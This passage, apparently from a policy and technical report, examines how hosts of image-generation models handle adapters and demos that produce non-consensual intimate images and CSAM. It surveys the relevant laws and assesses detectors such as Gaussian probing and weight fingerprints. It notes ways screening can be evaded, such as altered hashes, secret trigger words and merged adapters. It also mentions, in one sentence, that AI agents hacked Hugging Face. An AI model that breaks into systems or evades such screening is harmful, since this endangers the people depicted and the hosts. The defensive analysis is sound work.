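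Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because Spaces that advertise sexual content would receive a higher proportion of sexual requests. That is reasonable for those Spaces, but the figure may be too high for ordinary ones. People whom other tools have refused have more reason to try an unfamiliar demo than people who want to restore a family photograph, who can use a well-known one. The error message could also have inflated the count, because the researchers removed duplicates but would have counted a reworded request as a new one. Without account details, nobody can tell how many people made the 1,081 requests. Even if the true share for a typical demo were a third of the reported one, roughly one request in four would be sexual.

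Hugging Face's response reached the public mainly through WIRED. The company acknowledged a "gap" in how widely developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that checking every prompt and generated image on the site was technically impossible. Bouchaud, however, had told WIRED that the company could easily filter a system's inputs and outputs.

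Both claims are probably too strong. A Space can run almost any program, so Hugging Face has no single point where it could check every instruction and picture. But many Spaces use Gradio, a toolkit that Hugging Face owns, which has standard parts for uploading and displaying pictures. A filter in those parts, switched on by default, would miss custom programs but cover many ordinary demos. Hugging Face could also make a working filter a condition of free computing time.

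A host can test a demo without reading its code or intercepting its users' requests. An August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics' web summary of the audit, describes a prototype that automatically checks whether an app can produce NCII. AI Forensics ran it on Spaces and found some that could. If each test took a minute, checking all 1.5 million Spaces one after another would take almost three years, but checking the 1,000 most popular image editors would take less than 17 hours. An author could change a demo after it passed, so the host would have to repeat the tests.

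The audit drew attention from several governments. Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue on 30 July (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how many the company had removed, and whether it had ever tried the filtering that it called impossible. She also asked how people could report that someone had used a tool on the site to make intimate images of them. Hassan requested answers by 20 August, although a senator's letter can't compel a company to reply.

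France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

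### Which legal duties cover model files

Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2024 that model hosts were in a kind of "regulatory vacuum", because neither platform laws nor AI laws covered them. Several laws now apply to hosts, but the ones with the clearest deadlines still concern pictures rather than model files.

| Law | Picture on a model's page | Stored model file | Demo that the host runs |
|---|---|---|---|
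| EU Digital Services Act | Must come down after a valid notice if illegal | The same, if a law makes supplying the file illegal | The same, with the AI Act's new bans as a possible ground |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours after a valid request | Not covered | Covers a picture only once someone publishes it |
| UK 48-hour removal plan | 48 hours after a report | Not covered | Covers a picture only once someone shares it |
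| UK tool offences | Not their subject | Covered if the file is for making prohibited images | Covered if the demo is for making them |
| Australian standard | Covered for the most serious categories, including child abuse | Names hosts of model files expressly | Covered if controls are too weak |

#### The European Union

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires every hosting service to let people report illegal content electronically. A host isn't liable for a user's illegal content if it doesn't know about it, but a sufficiently precise notice can count as knowledge. The host then has to remove the content promptly or risk liability. Hosts have no general duty to search for illegal content.

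The Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, either in itself or through a related activity. A model file can meet this definition, but only if some other law makes it illegal to supply the file. The AI Act's bans apply to AI systems, so they don't clearly cover an adapter on its own. A complaint about an adapter would therefore depend on national law, and the same file could be illegal content in one member state and lawful in another.

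The case against a working demo is much stronger, because a demo counts as an AI system. Even an image editor with no obvious sexual purpose, like many in the audit, seems to fall under the AI Act's ban on systems without reasonable safeguards if one plain instruction regularly makes it undress the person in a photograph. An authority would still have to decide whether the provider was Hugging Face or the author of the Space, who may be a hobbyist the Act doesn't cover.

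#### The United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, including sexual deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. CaraComp's *Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that 48 states have their own laws on sexual deepfakes.

Suppose a woman finds an adapter that generates her likeness on a page with one explicit sample picture. She can use the federal law to have the picture removed within two days. The uploader loses an advertisement for the adapter, but the adapter itself can stay, and anyone with the link can still use it to make more pictures. If the page never had a sample picture, she can't request any removal under the law. The law also doesn't cover a picture that a demo returns privately to one visitor until someone publishes it.

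American companies must report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it, but they don't have to search for it. This duty is hard to apply to an adapter that contains no images. Section 230, the law that protects sites from most lawsuits over their users' posts, makes it difficult to sue a company for storing someone else's file. Its protection is less certain when the company's own computers generate an image.

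#### The United Kingdom

In February 2026 the British government announced that it would give platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after they are reported, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. It is unclear whether the deadline is in force yet. The rule covers images, so it would leave the same gap as the American law.

The Online Safety Act 2023, the main British law on user-generated content, is less clear about model files. It defines content to include "data of any description", which plainly covers a file of weights. But its test for illegal content refers to words, images, speech and sounds, and weights are none of these. Ofcom, the regulator, could resolve the doubt by issuing guidance on model files, or Parliament could amend the test.

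The two new offences on image generators apply to the tools themselves. A host that stores an adapter for making CSAM could plead ignorance under section 72, but probably not after receiving a detailed complaint. British law on paedophile manuals similarly protects a service that unknowingly stores one for a user, if it removes the manual promptly after finding out.

Section 99 covers tools for making intimate images of adults, and its main test includes no defence of ignorance. If hosting a file counts as supplying it, a site would need to show that it took all reasonable steps to prevent the creation of intimate images without consent. A site would find this hard to show for a demo that was advertised for undressing people and had no filter. A general image editor is less likely to fall under section 99.

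#### Australia

Australia has a rule written for model hosts. eSafety's *Fact sheet registration DIS Standard* (2024) defines a "model distribution platform" as a service whose purposes include making models available and which lets users upload them. After a public consultation, eSafety limited the category to sites that host other people's models, according to its *Fact sheet Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024). The category therefore excludes a developer that publishes only its own weights on its own site.

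The rule also treats running a model separately. An online generator without adequate controls can fall into another category, high impact generative AI, which may include some nudification apps. A service leaves that category if its controls make prohibited output unlikely, which gives developers a reason to add them. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) lets the regulator demand documents about a service's risk assessments.

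The standard is stronger on CSAM than on NCII because it concentrates on the most serious categories of illegal material. Some companies also dispute that it applies to them. In a letter included in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub argued that it isn't a model distribution platform because models typically take up several gigabytes and its site normally blocks files larger than 100 MiB. That is a good argument for base models but a poor one for adapters, because a 20 MB adapter fits within the limit.

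Hugging Face's new terms show that a regulator can get a host to change its written rules. Eight months later, however, the AI Forensics audit found almost no safeguards in the code of popular demos. The duty on uploaders had evidently led few of them to add filters.

### Consent, identity checks and shared lists

A host could require proof of consent before it publishes an adapter of a real person. The person depicted might record a short live video, which the host would compare with pictures made with the adapter, and then say separately whether they consent to training, sexual use and publication. Civitai had no such check for requesters who claimed that the pictures showed themselves or a spouse.

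Checking consent would be manageable. At the end of 2024, uploaders were adding almost 2,400 models of celebrities a month to Civitai, or about 80 a day. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 13 hours a day, or about two full-time jobs. Most of those models would presumably have failed the check, so the number of uploads would soon have fallen.

Concealment is a bigger problem for a consent rule than cost. Someone who hides an adapter's subject behind a name like "Test model" won't declare that it needs a consent form, so the rule requires a way to detect undeclared likeness adapters and a penalty for hiding them. The rule would also block most satirical adapters, since few politicians will consent to a model that mocks them. A host could exempt public figures, but an adapter allowed for satire could also produce NCII of a president. Hosts could avoid this by running satirical adapters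 only as filtered demos, although users couldn't download them.

Identity checks on uploaders would make bans more effective and help the police find people who commit crimes. They would also expose people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a performer who shares lawful erotic models under a stage name. Stokel-Walker notes that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026, so a store of passport scans there would be a serious risk. An outside company could verify each uploader's identity and send the host only a confirmation.

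Checking everyone seems excessive when a small share of accounts does most of the uploading. A site could instead require identification only before an account posts its second celebrity model. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 accounts on Civitai that had posted celebrity models, of which 1,397 had posted only one. Under this rule, about half of the accounts would never have faced a check, yet the rule would have covered 31,635 of the 34,439 uploads, or 92%. The real figure would be lower because people could open a new account for each model, though that would be tedious for someone with 975 models to post.

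A narrow rule also matters to makers with ordinary interests. Most of those Kang and colleagues interviewed already shared models in private Discord groups. If a public site requires a passport from everyone who uploads a model of a drawing style or a hair texture, more of them may share only on Discord. The site would then lose harmless models, and researchers would find it harder to see what people make.

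Banning repeat uploaders is the easiest of these measures to justify, because it affects only people who have already broken the rules. The Digital Services Act requires many platforms to warn, then suspend, users who frequently post obviously illegal content. Most of the Hugging Face accounts that Transformer identified in 2025 stayed open, however. A ban doesn't remove copies that others have already downloaded, and a banned person can register again. But an account with hundreds of files lets people find them all in one place, and closing it also removes files that nobody has reported yet.

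Hosts could also share lists of the files they remove. 404 Media's reporter received a spreadsheet of the models that Civitai had deleted, with each model's name, old address and hash. A list of 50,000 such hashes is about 1.6 MB, so Hugging Face could check every upload against it with very little computation. An uploader can avoid a match by changing one bit of the file, but people who copy thousands of models may not bother, especially if they want their copies to match the originals.

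The harder problem is deciding which files belong on the list. Civitai removed its models of real people, including harmless ones, under pressure from payment companies. If every host blocked everything on Civitai's list, they would all be enforcing one site's commercial decision. Each entry should therefore give the reason for removal, so that a host can automatically block files for making CSAM, review likeness adapters itself and ignore files removed only for breaking another site's rules. Uploaders also need a way to appeal, because a mistaken entry could get their file blocked on every site that uses the list.

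The list shouldn't include the names of the people depicted, because a leaked list of names and old web addresses would help people look for copies. A list of hashes and reasons would be much less useful to them. Existing services for intimate images let a person create a hash on her own device and send it to participating platforms without sending the picture. This is harder with an adapter, because the person depicted would first have to find and download a file someone else made. Hosts and trusted charities would therefore have to do most of the reporting for her.

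Voluntary commitments have a weaker record. In 2024, Civitai joined the child-safety pledge led by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, which commits companies to keep tools for making CSAM off their services. It continued to host adapters for generating images of real people until it was about to lose card payments. Hugging Face has published work on research ethics, and in 2024 a group of its executives called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" in *Teen Vogue*, according to Transformer. A year later, 404 Media found thousands of adapters for generating images of real people on Hugging Face.

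A pledge can still be useful if outsiders can check it. Companies could publish how many model files people reported, how long each removal took, and how many deleted files returned. Thorn's annual report relies on what companies said about themselves, so it can't provide that check. An auditor could instead report a set of known files and measure the response, much as Transformer did when it sent Hugging Face a list of addresses and then checked which ones still worked.

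## Screening uploads without generating images

Journalists and outside auditors can report only the files they find. A host receives every upload before anyone can download it, so it has a chance to stop a harmful adapter before copies spread. Checking an adapter by loading it, trying some prompts and looking at the pictures takes too long, can easily miss a hidden subject, and is illegal if the pictures turn out to be CSAM.

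### Why a host can't simply run the adapter

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, timed several methods for testing whether an adapter can generate images of a given celebrity. These methods search for a prompt that works, then classify the resulting images. The most accurate took about 19 minutes per adapter and was right 75% of the time. At that speed, a single processor would need more than three and a half years to check 100,000 uploads for one person, and the host would have to repeat the process for each additional person.

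The search is slow partly because a host rarely knows an adapter's trigger words, the words that call up its subject. Yuan and colleagues collected the page details of 100,200 adapters on Civitai and found that most listed none. Some makers use meaningless strings of letters that nobody would guess. Every prompt a moderator tries can therefore produce innocent pictures, even if the adapter produces prohibited ones when given the right word.

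A faster search would not help with CSAM, because a moderator whose test produced such an image might have committed a crime. Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, adds that repeatedly producing these images can harm the people who evaluate them.

In *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026) start from the same two constraints: nobody should generate images from a suspicious model, and its maker may have disguised the prompts that work. They propose combining several kinds of inspection but leave controlled experiments to future work. Other researchers have since tested some methods of this kind on real adapters.

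### Matching exact copies

A host can start by checking whether an upload's hash matches that of a file already identified as harmful. SHA-256, the hash function that Civitai uses for its models, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. It processes the file in 64-byte blocks and mixes each into a running result, so every bit affects the final number. The hash doesn't depend on the file's name or web page, so it stays the same if someone downloads an adapter, renames it "Test model" and posts it on another site.

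There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so two different files will practically never share one by accident. A host can therefore reasonably block a match automatically, as long as the file was on the list for a good reason.

The people who re-uploaded Civitai's deleted models have an index outside the site where visitors can already find copies by searching by hash as well as by name or old address, 404 Media reported.

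But SHA-256 can't recognise a file that is almost the same. Changing a single bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash, so comparing two hashes doesn't show how similar the files are. People make such changes for ordinary reasons, such as storing the weights at lower precision to save space or correcting a note in the file's header, and the adapter still draws the same face. A host can avoid the problem of header changes by hashing only the weights, but any change to the weights still produces a new hash. Training a replacement on the same photographs also produces a new hash, because training involves random numbers and won't give exactly the same weights twice.

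Images are easier to match than model files because hosts can use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or slightly edits an image. Ofcom has extended hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. Those rules concern images, and model files have no established equivalent of a perceptual hash.

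### What descriptions leave out

If a file matches no list, the next easiest evidence to check is its metadata, which consists of the title, tags and description on its page and any notes that the training software saved inside it. Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examined this metadata for the 63,288 adapters in their survey.

The amount of information in each file depended mainly on the training software. One program, which accounted for 21% of the adapters, saves a long header with the training settings, details of the training images, and how often each trigger word appeared in the captions. Another, which accounted for 45%, records little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. The remaining adapters varied. A host may therefore learn a great deal about one adapter and almost nothing about a similar one.

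These headers are still worth reading. About two-thirds of the adapters came from software that records a trigger word, while most of the Civitai pages that Yuan and colleagues examined didn't give one. Africa and colleagues could also identify the base model for 98% of the adapters, so a host would know which detector to use. But a base model and a trigger word like "sks" don't show whom or what the adapter depicts.

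Of the 13,224 adapters in the survey with detailed headers, only 22 had the full combination of features that Africa and colleagues associated with a deliberately hidden subject. This suggests that most uploaders aren't trying to hide anything in this way, but the count would miss anyone who deleted or rewrote the header, as someone hiding a subject might well do. The weights are harder to falsify because the adapter needs them to work.

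### Gaussian probing

Specialising a model directly for harmful output depends on the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning leaves traces in how the model behaves. Zewe reported that Vinith Suriyakumar, Ashia Wilson and other MIT researchers worked with Boston University and Thorn on Gaussian probing, a way to detect those traces without generating an image.

The host loads the adapter into its base model and gives the model random noise, with no prompt. As the network removes the noise step by step, the software records its activations, the numbers passing through selected layers. It then repeats the process with new noise and averages the results. In simplified notation, the summary of an adapter Δ is

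Ψ(Δ) = (1 / mT) Σᵢ Σₜ h(θ + Δ, νᵢ, t)

Here ν₁ to ν_m are the m noise samples, T is the number of steps, and h is the list of activations at step t when the base model θ runs with the adapter. A simple classifier then sorts the summary into one of three groups: ordinary, adult sexual content or CSAM.

Random noise depicts nothing, and every adapter for a given base model goes through the same procedure, so any consistent difference between two summaries comes from the adapters. Averaging over many samples removes most of the variation due to the noise.

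The software never decodes the activations into an image. Suriyakumar told Zewe that the team also never runs the model to the end. This is a sensible precaution because the compressed grid left after the last step might count as a visual depiction under American law.

A classifier of this kind can succeed by detecting how an adapter was trained rather than what it depicts. In about a thousand SDXL adapters from Civitai, the MIT team found that makers of sexual adapters typically used a rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others, along with other settings that tend to produce larger changes to the weights. A classifier given only the size of those changes did about as well as one given a compressed version of the weights. An uploader could change these settings without changing what the adapter depicts.

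The team therefore removed this clue from the test adapters and measured the effect with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful file higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. It fell from 0.920 to 0.832 for the classifier based on compressed weights, but rose from 0.924 to 0.943 for Gaussian probing, which suggests that Gaussian probing was responding to what the adapters had learned.

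For the main test, organisations authorised to hold CSAM adapters let the team run the method without handling the underlying material. The comparison group was around 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai. Gaussian probing detected every CSAM adapter in the test.

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Noise samples per adapter | Found | Lowest recall that fits the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
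| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | 18 | 85% |
| SDXL | 34 | 512 | 34 | 92% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 74 | 4 | 74 | 96% |

The last column accounts for the possibility that a detector found every adapter by chance. If its true recall is r, the chance of finding all n adapters is rⁿ, and the column gives the r for which this chance is 5%. For example, a detector that misses 15% of CSAM adapters would still find all 18 about one time in 20.

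Even these bounds apply only if future adapters are like the ones tested. The team withheld details of where the CSAM adapters came from, for good reason, so outsiders can't tell whether a few people made most of them. The FLUX result is particularly hard to interpret. With four noise samples instead of 512, the random error in the average is about 11 times as large, yet the classifier made no mistakes on the CSAM adapters. The difference between the groups may be very large, or the 74 adapters may have shared some other trait, such as one maker's training habits.

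The false-positive rate, the share of harmless adapters wrongly flagged, is less clear. In the paper's text, the rate is highest for FLUX, where the classifier labelled 4.21% of ordinary adapters and 1.90% of adult ones as CSAM. A figure caption gives rates of under 1% for ordinary adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 2–4% for adult adapters. Both accounts could be right, or the text may have swapped the two FLUX figures. A host should plan for a rate of up to about 4%.

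Some of the flags on adult adapters may have been correct, because the adapters' makers could have included CSAM in the training pictures. The team recommends investigating these adapters further. Zewe's figure of 100% accuracy covers only the CSAM adapters, so it doesn't reflect these flags.

### Weight fingerprints

Africa and colleagues don't run the model at all. They read the adapter's weights directly, which a host can do on an ordinary processor. The first step is to split the adapter's correction to each matrix, BA, into a sum of simple parts:

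BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular value decomposition splits the adapter's change into parts, ordered from strongest to weakest. The first part adds the pattern u₁ to the output in proportion to how closely the incoming numbers match the pattern v₁, and the number σ₁ sets the strength of that part. The leading left singular vector, u₁, is therefore the output pattern of the adapter's strongest change.

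To see why u₁ tracks the subject, take an adapter of a particular woman and suppose that one part does all the work. For an input x, the correction is

BAx = γ(a·x)w

where a is the cue that activates the adapter, such as a trigger word, w is the direction that moves the picture towards her face, and γ is the strength. In this case u₁ points along w. Choosing another trigger word changes a, and strengthening the adapter changes γ, but neither changes w. If w changed much, the model would no longer draw her.

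Real adapters have several parts, so u₁ only approximates w. Africa and colleagues use a standard result to show when the approximation is good. If the strongest part exceeds the second by a gap g, and everything else disturbs the matrix by at most ε, which must be smaller than g, then

sin(angle between u₁ and w) ≤ ε / (g − ε)

With a gap of 1 and a disturbance of 0.1, the angle is at most about 6 degrees. If an adapter has learned two subjects about equally well, the gap is close to zero and the result puts no useful limit on the angle.

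Experiments support using the output side. In one comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, u₁ identified an adapter's subject with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.822 for v₁. Adding the second and third output patterns raised the score only to 0.985. The fingerprint consists of the u₁ vectors from 16 matrices, joined into a list of 12,480 numbers that a simple classifier can categorize.

Africa and colleagues trained only harmless adapters. Their main collection had 957 in seven categories: human age groups, animal and plant genera, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The classifier's AUROC averaged 0.976 across the seven categories and reached 0.993 on the narrower task of telling apart adapters trained on faces of children, youths and adults. All the faces were synthetic and came from one dataset, so differences between photo collections can't explain that result. A classifier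 also couldn't work out the rank, learning rate or type of training from the fingerprint, which suggests that the fingerprint reflects the subject and not the maker's settings.

Source material still makes some difference to accuracy. Birds appeared in two datasets, so the researchers could train a bird detector on one and test it on the other. Its AUROC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when they mixed the datasets. Uploaders will nearly always use pictures from sources that weren't in the detector's training data, so the lower figures may be closer to what a host should expect.

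The age detector produced no false flags on 627 harmless adapters of other subjects. It never gave any age group a probability above 70%, and its top probability averaged 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. This result is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%, or nearly 500 false flags in 100,000 uploads.

It also gave no confident result for 100 adapters of people that had no age label. This avoids false alarms, but the people in those pictures presumably had apparent ages, so the detector may recognise age less well when an adapter's training pictures differ from those used to develop it. In a more encouraging test, the detector's score for "child" rose steadily as the share of children in an adapter's training pictures rose from 10% to 90%, passing the halfway point when the share was about 55%.

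A host can't identify CSAM adapters by depicted age alone, because many lawful adapters depict children, such as a parent's for family portraits or an illustrator's for a picture book. A CSAM screen would have to recognise adapters that combine depictions of children with sexual content. Africa and colleagues didn't train or test any adapter with that combination, so their results show that the method is promising but not how often it would find real CSAM adapters.

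Africa and colleagues tested adapters that revealed the subject's age only in response to a secret word. The AUROC fell to 0.83 on average, though it was 0.96 for adapters of children. The paper compares the average with a "chance floor" of 0.33, but guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, so the margin over chance is smaller than that comparison suggests. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the fingerprint, and withheld the details.

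The two methods complement each other. Africa and colleagues ran a version of Gaussian probing on their own adapters. It scored 0.986 across the seven categories, slightly better than fingerprinting, but did worse on age, at 0.967. Combining the methods raised the seven-category score to between 0.993 and 0.995. A host could fingerprint every file, since this takes little computation, and use its graphics processors for files with high or uncertain scores.

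### Recognising a real person

A host has more freedom when it looks for likeness adapters of adults, because it can lawfully make an ordinary portrait to see who appears. It can also search for a particular person without making any picture. Yuan and colleagues' method takes about ten photographs of her, adds noise to each, and compares how well the model removes it with and without the adapter:

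difference = ‖ε_adapted − ε‖² − ‖ε_base − ε‖²

Here ε is the noise the software added, and the other two terms are the estimates from the adapted and base models. If the adapter has learned her face, its error should be unusually low on pictures of her compared with pictures of other people. The full method measures this at many noise levels and reduces the influence of the prompt, so the host doesn't need to know the trigger word.

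Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 174 celebrity adapters from Civitai, checking each one once against the right person and once against an unrelated subject. Their reported rates correspond to 12 missed matches and nine false ones, or 94% accuracy. In the wider test, which also covered cartoons, games and films, many of the errors involved closely related subjects, such as characters from the same film. The method can't lawfully be used in this form to screen for CSAM, because it needs example pictures of the prohibited subject.

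This method suits a host responding to a complaint. After about seven minutes of preparation per adapter, each further search takes 54 seconds. Searching the 33,804 adapters that Civitai had flagged as depicting real people would take one processor about three weeks, so a company with a few dozen processors could answer a complaint within a day. Checking one new upload against all 16,078 people on Wagner and Cetinic's list would take ten days, which is far too slow for routine screening.

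*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, a method that tries to identify an adapter's subject without a name or any photographs. SCOPE uses the input patterns v₁ and v₂, which Africa and colleagues found less informative about the subject but which help in finding a prompt. It builds prompts from words and word fragments, and keeps those that match the input patterns most closely. It generates pictures only after this step, using a short list of prompts with and without the adapter. It then picks a prompt whose pictures are consistent, resemble those from the other promising prompts, and differ from the base model's.

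For an adapter of Brad Pitt, the winning prompt was mostly gibberish but contained both "brad" and "pitt". Qiu and colleagues measured success by the distance between the resulting pictures and reference pictures of the subject. Zero is a perfect match, and they counted anything up to 0.3 as a success. For real people on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average distance was 0.078, compared with 0.396 for the best competing method that also had no information about the subject. When makers had used meaningless trigger words, the average for real and invented people across two base models rose from 0.129 to 0.252, which is still under the limit.

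A moderator could look at these pictures and recognise an actress even if the page was just called "LORA". A private person would be harder to recognise, though the host could compare the pictures with a photograph from someone who had complained. Neither method would show whether the person had consented, so the host would still have to ask for proof of consent.

Because SCOPE generates pictures, a host should use it only after screening the file for CSAM, and even then some risk would remain. Qiu and colleagues warn that finding nothing doesn't show an adapter is harmless. They tested SCOPE only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, while most of the adapters in Africa and colleagues' survey were built on FLUX.

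### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if harmful files are rare. Suppose a host receives 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are CSAM adapters, and its detector finds all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Nobody knows the true number of harmful uploads, so the 100 is only an assumption. The other 99,900 files produce 999 false flags, and the share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

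100 / (100 + 999) ≈ 9%

Ten out of every eleven flagged uploaders would have done nothing wrong. The result changes greatly with the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 4% | 3,996 | 2% |

A screener's precision, the share of flagged files that are actually harmful, depends as much on how common harmful files are as on its false-positive rate. If a screener caught every harmful file and wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 harmless ones, its precision would be about 50% with 1,000 harmful uploads and about 1% with ten.

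To reach 90% precision in the original example, a host would need a detector with a false-positive rate of about 0.011%. To show with reasonable confidence that a detector met that rate, the host would have to test it on around 27,000 harmless adapters without a false positive. None of the published CSAM tests is close to that size.

Searches for one person have the same problem. Nine false matches in 174 is a rate of about 5%. Among 33,804 adapters, that rate would produce roughly 1,750 false matches in a search for a woman who might appear in two of them. After the CSAM check, the host could narrow down the matches by generating portraits from those adapters and comparing the portraits with her photographs.

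Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files and their mistakes were independent, both would flag only about ten of the 99,900. Africa and colleagues' results suggest that fingerprints and Gaussian probing make partly different mistakes, but they will misclassify some of the same adapters. Requiring agreement also lets a harmful file through if either detector misses it. If each independently detects 95% of harmful files, both will flag about 90%.

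People therefore have to review the flags, and for suspected CSAM they have to do so without generating images. They can check the upload's page and sample images, the captions in the file's header, the uploader's other files, and any entry for the same hash in an outside index. At 20 minutes each, 1,099 flags would take one person about nine weeks. A large company could afford this, particularly if reviewers start with the highest scores.

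The host should keep a flagged file off the site until someone has reviewed it, and tell the uploader how to appeal. It shouldn't close an account or accuse anyone based on a score that is wrong ten times out of eleven. Sending every flag to the authorities would also waste their time. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children already received more than 1.5 million reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2025, according to Zewe.

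Reviewers can't leave flagged files in a queue for months, because a high score might prevent a host from using ignorance as a defence under section 72 of the British Act, once it is in force. Hosts would benefit from an agreed way to pass such files quickly to an organisation legally authorised to examine them.

Reviewing flagged files doesn't show how many harmful files the detector missed. To measure that, an authorised organisation could run the host's detector on CSAM adapters it already holds and report the results. The host should have the test repeated regularly, because uploaders will adapt. The MIT team asks researchers who find weaknesses in Gaussian probing to report them privately, so that organisations using it with Thorn have time to fix them.

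The team also warns that automatic filtering can become censorship without clear policies and human oversight. A host that has built a detector for CSAM could easily train another for lawful nudity or political satire. It should therefore publish the categories it screens for and get outside review before adding a new one.

### What upload screening misses

All of these methods examine one adapter at a time, so they miss pairs that are harmful only together. Yuan and colleagues leave combined adapters to future work, and Qiu and colleagues didn't test merged ones. Africa and colleagues predict from theory that blending adapters can displace the direction their fingerprint uses, and that using several directions would only partly solve this.

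Each new base model also needs its own detector, because the layers and dimensions differ. Africa and colleagues built separate detectors for SDXL and FLUX.1 schnell, with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.978 on age. A host could train 300 harmless adapters for a new model in about 75 hours, at 15 minutes each, and use them to build a fingerprint detector. Gaussian probing, as the MIT team tested it, takes longer to extend because the classifier has to learn from real CSAM adapters. Authorised organisations will have few of those when a model is new, so for a time people will be making harmful files that hosts have no tested way to recognise.

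The methods are also designed for adapters rather than complete checkpoints. A host that knows a checkpoint's base model can subtract the original weights and examine the difference, but this is harder for a merged model with several parents. The MIT team hopes to find out whether Gaussian probing can detect harmful capabilities in base models before anyone adapts them.

Many files never reach a host that screens uploads. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the Internet Watch Foundation found in 2023 that people on dark-web forums were sharing guides to making AI-generated CSAM, including one on training models with existing abuse images. Someone who trains a model this way can keep it on a private machine or pass it directly to others.

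Screening might still help once police have a suspect's computer. Adapters found outside hosting sites may have no description, but Africa and colleagues suggest that fingerprints could identify the harmful ones. An investigator with thousands of unnamed 20 MB files could score each one on an ordinary processor, without generating images, and examine the highest-scoring files first.
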